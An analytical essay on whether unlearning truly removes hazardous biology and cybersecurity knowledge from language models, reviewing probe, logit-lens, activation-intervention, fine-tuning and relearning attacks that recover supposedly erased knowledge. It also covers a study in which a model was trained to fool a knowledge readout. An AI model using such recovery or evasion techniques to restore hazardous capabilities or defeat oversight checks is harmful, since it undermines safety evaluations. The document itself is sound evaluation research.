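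If a probe predicts race from $h$ better than chance on tweets outside its training set, then $h$ contains information about race in that collection. The tweets must be new because a large probe can memorise the labels of its training tweets. The probe must also get its information about each new tweet only from $h$. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on text containing the answers breaks this condition.

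A researcher who wants to know how much information is left should therefore use the most accurate probe available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, against the then common preference for simple probes. They were studying grammar, but the reasoning is general. For two balanced groups, the attribute carries one bit of information. If a probe's average loss on new examples is 0.9 bits, the activations contain at least 0.1 bits about the attribute. This lower bound still holds if another probe does worse, and a better probe can raise it.

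A failed reading has no such force. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) splits a probe's loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(z) - I(z;h) + KL$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the activations, and $KL$ measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The loss is high when the activations contain little information about the attribute, and also when the probe is poor. In the two-number example, $I(z;h)$ and $KL$ are both one bit and cancel, so the adversary's loss is one bit, the same as if the encoder had removed all the information about the attribute.

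Encryption is the standard example of information that is present but unreadable. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observe that an opponent's encrypted messages contain full information about the opponent's plans, but someone with limited computing power and no key learns almost nothing from them. They therefore define information relative to a chosen family of predictors. Under this definition, processing can increase information, as when decryption makes a message easier to use.

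One can reasonably object to the demand that every attack fail. Nobody expects a cipher to resist an opponent with unlimited computing power, so perhaps an unlearned model needs to resist only the attackers it will meet, such as those with a limited budget, a set number of queries or a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The objection is sound, but the developer must then say which attackers the claim covers. A cipher's security also rests on a specific computational problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, whereas a low score on one benchmark shows only that one procedure failed.

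### Five predictions

The first prediction is that any score a developer uses to train a method or choose its settings will make removal look more complete than it is. Many changes to a model lower such a score, but only some of them remove information, and optimising the score does not favour those. In Gonen and Goldberg's case, a fixed measure of gender failed in this way. The case is relevant because it involved no adversary, and unlearning methods such as RMU don't use one either. It would count against the prediction if a range of methods stayed near chance on tests that played no part in training or tuning. Those tests would have to recover the knowledge easily from the original model, since a test too weak to do that would fail on any model.

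Second, unlearning should remove some of the knowledge but not all of it, so attackers should recover less than the original model had, just as the fresh probes of 2018 recovered less after adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) similarly reports that a logistic-regression probe trained after adversarial training still recovered a considerable amount about the attributes, though its accuracy fell at some settings of that training.

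The demographic evidence is less consistent on this point than on the first. Nearly all the demographic information survived in the chest X-rays and when tested with most of Ravfogel and colleagues' other kernels. But their erasure cut a standard measure of association between gendered names and the arts or sciences from 1.56 to about 0.74, so the same intervention appears to have little effect on one test and a substantial effect on another. The prediction would be wrong if low-effort attacks regularly restored the original score in full, or if strong attacks recovered no more than they could from a model never exposed to the knowledge.

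The third prediction is that if a developer strengthens the same defence, leakage should fall unevenly and general ability should suffer. Elazar and Goldberg's results on their skewed training data illustrate this. A standard adversary cut the probe's accuracy from 23.5 points above chance to 10.6. Every larger adversary left more leakage, between 13.8 and 19.4 points. Five adversaries together cut the probe's accuracy to 8.6 points above chance, but sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%, from 79.5% with no adversary and 76.8% with one.

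Some loss of useful information is unavoidable when it overlaps with the unwanted information. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that if the task label reveals something about the attribute, keeping all the information about the label means keeping some about the attribute. They reduce this conflict by preserving only the information that the representation adds about the label once the attribute is known. Biology has the same kind of overlap, since a fact about how a virus spreads is useful for both vaccines and weapons. If adjusting an unlearning setting steadily reduced what later attackers could recover without reducing general ability, that would count against the prediction. Confirming the prediction would be weaker evidence for the analogy, because almost any crude edit to a model does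 more damage as it gets stronger.

The fourth prediction is that knowledge the forget set covers thinly should survive best. The rare words in the 2018 tweets suggest that training changes little where it has few examples, but that evidence is only a correlation, so this is the least secure of the five predictions. *SHRED* counts much less coverage of the cybersecurity questions than of the biology questions in the forget text, so cybersecurity knowledge should survive better, relative to its starting level.

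The effect should also be stronger for gradient difference and NPO, which lower the probability of particular texts, than for RMU, which seems to react to the topic as a whole. A fact that is rare in the forget text may also be rare in the original training data, in which case the model may never have learned it properly. A fair test would therefore compare facts that the original model knew equally well. If coverage made no difference to recovery among these facts, the prediction would be wrong.

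Finally, outsiders who test the finished model should recover more from it than the method's developer did. A developer tends to use the same assumptions to design the defence and to test it, and has less reason to publish when the defence fails. Outsiders come later and can design their attack for the finished model. The inventors of one method for debiasing word embeddings mentioned in an extended version of their paper that words could stay indirectly biased, but according to Gonen and Goldberg, they did not measure how much of this bias was left after debiasing.

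A closer parallel comes from Gupta and colleagues, who retested two adversarial methods, including MaxEnt-ARL. The original papers had reported near-perfect removal of the demographic attribute on UCI Adult with a negligible loss of accuracy. In the retest, a classifier with the same architecture as the training adversary could not predict the attribute at all until the researchers rescaled the activations so that each coordinate had a similar range. Adding similar rescaling to the adversary during training made little difference. They concluded that such methods may only hide the information from the adversary.

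Publication bias could easily make this last prediction look confirmed. Teams that try and fail to break a published method often have nothing to publish, so the literature will contain more successful attacks than a fair sample would. The best evidence against the prediction would be outside tests that recovered no more than the developer's own tests had, and whose organisers had committed in advance to publishing the results.

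## Can fresh probes find hazardous knowledge after unlearning?

The 2018 test can be applied to unlearning almost unchanged, except that the fresh probe has to pick the correct answer to a hazardous question. Li and colleagues ran such a test on the predecessor of RMU in the first version of the WMDP paper. They trained a linear probe at every layer of Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B to choose among four options, using half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested it on the other half. If unlearning had only kept the knowledge out of the models' output, a probe at some layer should have found it. But the probes scored only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and Li and colleagues concluded that the method does not "merely mask or hide the information".

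In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, outside researchers Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on RMU and got the same result. They trained linear probes at each layer of Zephyr-7B after RMU and recovered nothing meaningful. They also probed a model unlearned with a different method, ELM. Those probes became much more accurate when the researchers put unrelated filler text before each question, so a low probe score on one set of prompts may not hold for another.

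Łucki and colleagues read the layers with the *logit lens*, which needs no training. Normally, a model's output step turns only the last layer's activations into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations of an earlier layer. They did this after every layer and took whichever of the letters A to D scored highest as the answer. For comparison, they also trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions about hazardous biology.

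| Zephyr-7B, biology questions | Score at the output | Score at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |

The three altered models show about equally little hazardous knowledge in their outputs. Probes of earlier layers recover more of this knowledge from the refusal-trained model than from the other two, as the demographic results would suggest. Probes recover the least from the RMU model, and its two-point gain is weak evidence of remaining knowledge because choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores usually raises the result.

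Łucki and colleagues intervened on the activations as the models ran, without changing any weights. The RMU model, which had looked the most thoroughly unlearned, recovered completely, scoring 64.7% against 64.4% for the original. The refusal-trained model reached 50.7% and the NPO model 45.1%. The intervention was the same for every question, so it could hardly have supplied the answers to 1,273 of them. The answers must already have been in the weights. For RMU, this is worse than the second prediction, which was that attackers would recover less than the original model had.

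### Why the probes missed it

A probe can only read what the model has computed. In the original Zephyr-7B, the logit lens can read correct answers at layer 19, but RMU disrupts the activations much earlier, at layer 7. *Beyond Forgetting* describes this as flooding the activations with noise, which obscures the model's access to the knowledge. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a keyword triggers it, it distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. As in the example of the founding years, the later layers could still recall the answer, but it never appears in a form that a simple probe can read.

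The low probe scores were therefore a false negative, because the model had the knowledge that the probes failed to detect. This kind of false negative could not occur in the 2018 experiment, because the tweet classifier's weights held no record of a new writer's race.

Łucki and colleagues point out that noise in the activations also disrupts the standard version of GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues had tried this search on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. With a version adapted to RMU, Łucki and colleagues raised the unlearned Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%.

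This supports the fifth prediction, that outsiders recover more than a method's developers do, but only because these outsiders changed the test. Jang and colleagues, also outsiders, repeated the linear probe and found no more than the developers had.

### A low reading taken as proof of removal

Researchers still interpret low probe scores as evidence of removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presents a method meant to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't have it. The method represents each answer option by the activation vector at its last token. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, it averages the difference between the correct option's vector and those of the wrong options. On a new question, it picks the option whose vector lies furthest in that direction.

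This works well on models that hide what they know. Dingeto trained Gemma-2-9b to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. The readout still found the correct option with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.30 on questions the model didn't know. After unlearning, the readings fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After RMU | After NPO | Questions the model never knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
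| Gemma-2-9b | 0.85 | 0.39 | – | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.51 | – |

Dingeto calls a drop to the level of unknown questions "evidence that the knowledge is gone and not held back at the output". The activations no longer seem to contain the answer, so it is reasonable to say that the knowledge isn't held back at the output, but this doesn't show that it is gone. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without a change to the weights, and Łucki and colleagues had already recovered much of it from an RMU version of Zephyr-7B using prompts alone. A positive control showed that the readout was working, but it doesn't distinguish between weights that have lost an answer and a model that has just failed to recall it.

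In one experiment, Dingeto trained a model specifically to defeat the readout. The readout fell to the level of unknown questions, yet the model still scored 0.71 when the trigger was present. Dingeto accepts that the method is valid only for models not trained to evade it, and that a little fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge.

### What the output layer can hide

Some methods don't scramble the early layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. The activations were nearly identical in the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in the later layers. If the earlier activations held the knowledge before unlearning, they probably still do, and a fresh probe is much more likely to find it than after RMU.

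*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how this could happen. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation vector $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a model is choosing between 1947, 1948 and 1949, and moving $R$ some distance in a direction $v$ adds 2 to every token's score. The probabilities don't change. If the position of $R$ along $v$ depends on the correct year, a probe can read the year from that position even though the output doesn't reveal it.

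The theorem covers directions that the output layer almost ignores. A direction $v$ of length one is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if

$$\min_\lambda \lVert Wv - \lambda\mathbf{1}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

In words, take the changes in all the scores from one unit step along $v$, subtract whichever constant $\lambda$ cancels them best, and the largest remainder is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the meaning of the correct answer, $Z$ the token the model produces, and $C$ the prompt with the text so far. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for answers with meaning $S$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the random variation around it. Then, under assumptions about how this variation behaves,

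$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. If $\mu_S$ follows a bell curve with variance 3, $\tau^2 = 1$, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then the activations contain at least one bit about the answer, and the output contains at most about 0.04 bits. The first bound depends on the layers that produce $R$. The second shrinks as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and $\varepsilon$ depends only on the output layer. So a developer could in principle make the output almost uninformative without changing what the activations encode.

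However, the two bounds measure different things, because only the bound on the output holds the prompt fixed. Activations always carry information about the question, and the question narrows down the answer. A question about a founding date, for example, limits the answer to a year. The activations can therefore carry well above zero information about the answer even in a model that never learned the fact. For a factual question, fixing the prompt also fixes the correct answer, so the output can't add any information about it, even in a model that answers perfectly.

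The remaining geometric point is that a probe can find the answer in a direction that the output layer does not use. The theorem assumes that such a direction exists and that the model stores the answer along it, so experiments are needed to show whether any unlearning method leaves knowledge there.

### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this with a more ambitious probe, which generates the answer in words instead of choosing one of four letters. They attached a new decoder to each layer, starting from a copy of the unlearned model's output layer. They trained each decoder on 80% of the question-answer pairs in the forget set to predict each answer token from that layer's activations, and tested it on the other 20%. They stopped training early when the decoder stopped improving.

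The experiments used three benchmarks. For TOFU, they used 400 questions about 20 invented authors and a Llama model with one billion weights. A separate language model judged whether each generated answer implied the true one. Almost every unlearning method leaked more from some hidden layer than at the output. For MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, the experiments used a Llama model with seven billion weights. The unlearned models reproduced almost none of the original wording at the output, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of it at several layers.

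One MUSE question asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005.

For the biology part of WMDP, they rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open ones and had a language model grade the answers on a four-point scale. With gradient difference, NPO and its simplified variant SimNPO, Zephyr-7B's output scored nearly zero, yet the decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from earlier layers. RMU had the lowest, and therefore best, multiple-choice score, at 31.2% against 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO, but it did considerably worse than both against the generative probes. Taken at face value, this repeats the gap between linear and nonlinear probes that Parikh and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

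### Could the probe have supplied the answers?

A decoder trained on forget-set answers learns something about the forget set. For a model the size of Zephyr-7B, the decoder has more than 100 million weights of its own, which is plenty to store what it learns. Testing on held-out questions rules out plain memorisation of the answers, but the decoder could still learn facts from the training answers that help it with the held-out questions.

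*TOFU* is especially vulnerable to this problem because the researchers split the data by question, not by author. There are 400 questions about 20 authors, so a decoder trains on about 16 answers about a typical author and is tested on the other four. If several of those 16 answers mention that the author writes about beekeeping, the decoder can learn to associate her name with beekeeping. It can then correctly answer a new question about the theme of her latest novel, even if the unlearned model has retained nothing about her except how to process her name. Putting all the questions about an author on the same side of the split would prevent this.

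The verbatim results on MUSE are harder to explain this way, because training on some articles teaches a decoder very little about the exact wording of others. But the score counts words that two texts share in the same order, so any fluent news story will score above zero.

A decoder trained on about a thousand biology answers in WMDP has learned what such answers tend to look like, and a grader that gives partial credit may reward a well-informed guess. The model whose own output serves as the comparison did not get this training. Some of the gap between decoder and output could therefore come from the training rather than from hidden knowledge.

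The most useful control would be to train the same decoders on a model never exposed to the hazardous knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such comparison. Their conclusion is probably right for RMU, because the activation intervention has already shown that the knowledge is still in the weights. For the other methods, their results show that the answers are easier to recover from hidden layers than from the output, but not how much of each answer came from the model rather than the decoder.

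### Training a model to defeat its probes

Their defence, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression or PARS, makes the probes part of the training. It starts from NPO with a retain loss and adds a decoder at each of four chosen layers. The procedure has two steps:

1. For the model as it currently stands, find the decoders that best predict each next token of the forget text from the activations at their layers.
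2. Change the model's weights so that the NPO loss and the retain loss go down and the decoders' loss goes up.

With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $P$ for the chosen layers and $\phi^*$ for the best decoders, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \left[L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain} - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell \in P} L_{probe}^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi^*)\right]$$

The minus sign rewards the model when its adversary fails, as in Elazar and Goldberg's formula. Four adversaries at different depths now predict words instead of a race label. This formula also requires the best possible decoder at every moment, whereas the 2018 adversary only had to be trained to keep up with the model as well as possible. Training can only approximate the best decoder. If the decoder falls behind, the model can raise the decoder's loss by making it confidently wrong, without removing any information. PARS also took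 two to three times as long to train as NPO.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PARS on TOFU and MUSE-News but not on WMDP, so their results are not direct evidence about hazardous knowledge. They also ran a relearning attack, fine-tuning each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The table gives scores before and after the attack, and lower scores mean less information was recovered. SAM is a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning.

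| Method | *TOFU* answers | MUSE, exact wording | MUSE, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 18.6, then 20.4 | 0.3, then 41.5 | 41.3, then 50.1 |
| SAM | – | 0.0, then 41.3 | 42.3, then 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0, then 20.4 | 0.9, then 26.8 | 40.1, then 45.3 |

PARS resisted relearning better than the other methods on MUSE, most clearly for exact wording. On TOFU, its advantage disappeared after relearning, and it ended level with NPO. The relearning attack probably taught the models something, because models unlearned with two other methods reproduced more of the MUSE articles after the attack than the original model had.

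The paper's summary of its results is more favourable than its tables. It reports that PARS cut recovery after relearning on MUSE by 61% for exact wording and 19% for questions, relative to SAM, but the scores in the table give 35% and 10%. It also claims "perfect" forgetting on *TOFU*, where PARS scored 13.0. Finally, it claims an 82.7% reduction in leakage when an attacker samples 64 answers to each question, but the tabulated scores are 84.3 for the original model and 73.7 for PARS, a reduction of about 13%.

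Reisizadeh and colleagues checked whether the *TOFU* models still showed signs of having trained on the forget text, using a score based on the probabilities each model assigns to the text's least likely tokens. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearning methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. They count lower as better, but PARS's score may be a warning sign, because a model never exposed to the text should score about the same on it as on similar text it hasn't seen. A score this extreme would help an attacker work out which texts the developer had tried to remove, just as a score far below chance on WMDP reveals which option is correct.

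The later tests also include an automated prompt attack, in which PARS leaked slightly less than the other methods. They include no new probes of a different kind, but new decoders of the kind used in training were run on the finished MUSE model. On the stag-party question, the layer 28 decoder produced an irrelevant phrase about Silicon Valley, while the decoders for three other methods recovered 2005. Layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS had trained against.

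The first prediction implies that the probe results for PARS probably make removal look more complete than it is, since PARS trained against this kind of decoder at this layer. A nonlinear probe or a decoder at one of the layers PARS left alone would be a much better test. Rescaling the activations before probing, as Gupta and colleagues did when they retested adversarial methods, would be even easier. The fifth prediction is that outsiders who try such tests will recover more than Reisizadeh and colleagues did. They published PARS in September 2026, so outsiders have had very little time to try.

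## Does fine-tuning bring unlearned knowledge back?

Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can reconnect the output to an answer that unlearning left in place. It can also teach the model the answer again. If a researcher fine-tunes an unlearned model on a passage about the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948, and the model then gives the correct year, either could have happened. As Łucki and colleagues note, Li and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning on the whole forget set can restore an RMU model's hazardous knowledge. That result doesn't show whether the knowledge survived unlearning or was learned again.

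### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back. They start with facts the developer wants to remove, chosen so that they reveal almost nothing about one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. After the developer applies unlearning to all of these facts, the researchers randomly split them into a group T, which the attacker receives, and a group V, which the attacker never sees. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the researchers measure its accuracy on V. They call this retraining on T.

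A model that meets their standard of removal, zero mutual information between the weights and the answers, should only be able to guess on V, however much it is fine-tuned on T. But if the unlearning only taught the model to avoid giving correct dates, fine-tuning on T reverses that habit and also brings back the dates in V, even though they were not in the fine-tuning data.

On this view, a developer should look for the unlearning procedure $U^*$ that does best against the strongest attack:

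$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{Attack} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(Attack_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

The developer removes T and V from the weights $\theta$, and the attacker then uses T to attack the resulting model. The score is the attacked model's accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this accuracy, and the developer chooses the removal procedure that minimizes this maximum. In practice, Deeb and Roger mainly tried one attack, so their scores are lower bounds on the maximum.

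They built four datasets:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- The MMLU dataset groups that test's subjects into ten categories with little overlap, five to forget and five to keep.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after an aggressive filter for near-duplicates and for questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

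They tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method, Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, but the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by making the model fail on one format. For the main comparison, they set each method's strength so that it reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%.

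### How much came back

They summarise the results with a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. On the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

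The formula uses raw accuracy, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model that only guessed would score 25% and still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%. That is 36.6 points above chance, or 81% of the original model's 45 points. Most of the knowledge came back even after correcting for guessing.

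Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this. On the Years dataset, the researchers increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining on T still restored high accuracy on V. Consistent with the third prediction, general ability suffered, but the knowledge remained largely recoverable.

For the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer had rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the models unlearned with these two methods must have scored below 35% on V. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods came close to what real removal would produce.

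Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test can detect hidden facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. The model then scored 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the ones it was allowed to keep. Retraining quickly raised its score on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore uncover hidden fine-tuned facts in at least this artificial case, which makes the low scores of the two methods more convincing.

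Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks such as *TOFU*, which first teach a model invented facts, will overstate how well the same methods remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. They tried only one dataset of this kind, though, and a small error changed the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. A reviewer's question led them to find the duplicates, and after they removed them, retraining no longer recovered the information for the two methods.

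A model could also pass this test with all its knowledge intact if the unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because fine-tuning on T would then not recover the facts in V.

### Recovery from a handful of examples

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the same Zephyr-7B models they had examined with the logit lens. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

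| Zephyr-7B, biology questions | After unlearning | After five forget-set examples | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Five passages can't contain the answers to several hundred questions. The retain set should contain none of the answers, since it covers general biology and excludes the hazardous material. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. So the second prediction, that attackers would recover less than the original model had, holds for NPO only when the attacker has little data, and even then it barely holds for RMU.

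A comparison with the tweets requires a common scale. One option is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

After RMU, the model scored 4.9 points above chance, 12% of the original 39.4. After fine-tuning on five examples, it scored 37.4 points above chance, or 95% of the original. Judging by the adversary's own score, no information about race was left in the sentiment task, but a new probe scored 6.0 points above chance, 41% of the original 14.5. For the other three pairs of task and attribute, between 61% and 84% remained.

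In both cases the first measurement made removal look far more complete than it was, which matches the first prediction. But the 41% and the 95% are not strictly comparable. The probe read vectors from a frozen encoder, whereas fine-tuning changed the language model itself. Retraining the tweet encoder could make it pick up race from the words again, so recovering race that way would not show what adversarial training had left behind. The baselines also differ. The 14.5 points come from the same kind of probe on an encoder trained without an adversary, and the 39.4 points come from the original language model's answers without fine-tuning.

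Shares of accuracy also differ from shares of information. If errors are spread evenly across the options, a guess that is right 56% of the time carries about 17% as many bits about race as one that is right 64.5% of the time. The same calculation for the RMU model gives 90%. The two cases are further apart in bits than in accuracy, so the size of the gap depends on the unit as well as on the models.

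The cybersecurity questions offer a rough check of the fourth prediction, that thinly covered knowledge should survive best, especially after methods that act on particular texts. The original model scored 42.6% on them. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7%. That is a surviving share of 95%, the same as in biology. For NPO, the share after fine-tuning was 85% in cybersecurity and 57% in biology. This fits the prediction, but Łucki and colleagues warn that the cybersecurity results are more volatile because the original score was much closer to chance. NPO had also removed much less cybersecurity knowledge to begin with.

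### Relearning from public text

An attacker may not need any of the forget set to restore unlearned knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, picked 15 WMDP questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer, had GPT-4 write general background on their subjects, and removed any text that answered the questions. After fine-tuning on this background, the model answered 70 questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 10. The average score of one model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2. In another set of tests on Zephyr-7B, NPO lowered the average from 5.92 to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08.

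The effect of fine-tuning depended on the subject of the text. On multiple-choice questions, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.7% without fine-tuning and 25.1% after fine-tuning on gibberish. It scored 47.8% after fine-tuning on relevant background in English, and 43.8% when the background was in German. Further training alone therefore did not undo the unlearning, and the relevant text didn't have to be in the same language as the questions.

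*Beyond Forgetting* similarly found that a small number of samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge of models unlearned by representation misdirection, while unrelated samples did not. Fine-tuning on one of the two hazardous fields also restored knowledge of the other. Biology papers don't teach computer security, so new learning can't easily explain this recovery, which suggests that a single disruption was blocking knowledge of both fields. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead identifies syntax as the overlooked cause of such failures, so researchers have not settled what makes a text related enough to restore knowledge.

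Hu and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that retraining a model on one piece of unlearned text can bring back another. They trained a model to memorise lists of common names, some of which repeated the pair "Anthony Mark", and then unlearned the lists. Next they retrained it only on the part of each list that ended with "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" rose too, though the retraining text never included it after "Anthony". When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the longest retraining brought it back in every test. With three repetitions it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. The unlearning had made both names less probable without breaking the association between them.

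They also checked whether the fine-tuning text could have supplied the answers. On *TOFU*, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on text that mentioned one book by each invented author, then asked for each author's other books. The model named the missing titles in more than 70% of tests when the unlearning had been light, and heavier unlearning made recovery harder. A model that had never been trained on these authors named none of the missing titles after the same fine-tuning.

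Multiple-choice scores can overstate how well fine-tuning restores an RMU model's ability to answer questions. In Hu and colleagues' tests, relearning raised an RMU model's multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%. But its free-text score rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original, and most of its free-text answers just repeated one token. A version of the test adapted to RMU raised the free-text score to 4.84, so the model had kept much more knowledge than those answers showed. The 62.4% that Łucki and colleagues report is also a multiple-choice score, so it shows that the model could again pick the right option, but not that it could explain the answer.

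### What fine-tuning predicts about other attacks

Fine-tuning tests may be useful even to a company that keeps its weights private. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether attacks on a model's weights or internal activations, including fine-tuning, could give a conservative estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve.

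The researchers used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions.

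| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |

Before the attacks, RR and ELM scored best on a measure that rewards low hazardous knowledge and intact general ability. Yet tampering recovered more hazardous knowledge from them than from RMU, so the earlier ranking was a poor guide to how much of it remained in the weights. The knowledge also came back in the gradient difference model, even though unlearning had left it barely able to write fluently. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights raised the hazardous knowledge score by more than 25 points. With TAR, which was built to resist tampering, the score rose to only 36%, but TAR had badly damaged the model's general ability.

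Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack on each of the 65 models. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, whose details most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A model that resists strong fine-tuning will therefore probably resist prompt attacks too, but the five exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed.

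The reverse inference, from successful fine-tuning to successful prompting, is much weaker. Fine-tuning brought RR close to its original score, but the best prompt attack added only two points. A developer who serves the model through a closed interface could reasonably say that the 66% overstates the risk from its users, but not that the knowledge is gone. The estimate also comes from a single base model, and Che and colleagues note that others may behave differently.

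### Results from 2026

The basic finding also held in a later model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test with separate facts T and V to Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the surviving share after retraining, with the original model's score as the baseline.

| RMU on Llama-3.1-8B | Original | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Surviving share |
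|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 91% |

The lower share for biology came with a drop in the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so some of the missing biology may reflect a badly damaged model more than selective removal. A different method, MLP Breaking, did less general damage, leaving an MMLU score of 58.7%. Retraining raised that model's biology score from 29.9% to 58.8%, a surviving share of 87%.

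These results also complicate the evidence for the fourth prediction. Cybersecurity knowledge again survived better than biology knowledge, but here the unlearning covered all the facts in both T and V. Thin coverage can't explain this difference, so it may not explain the similar one that Łucki and colleagues found with NPO.

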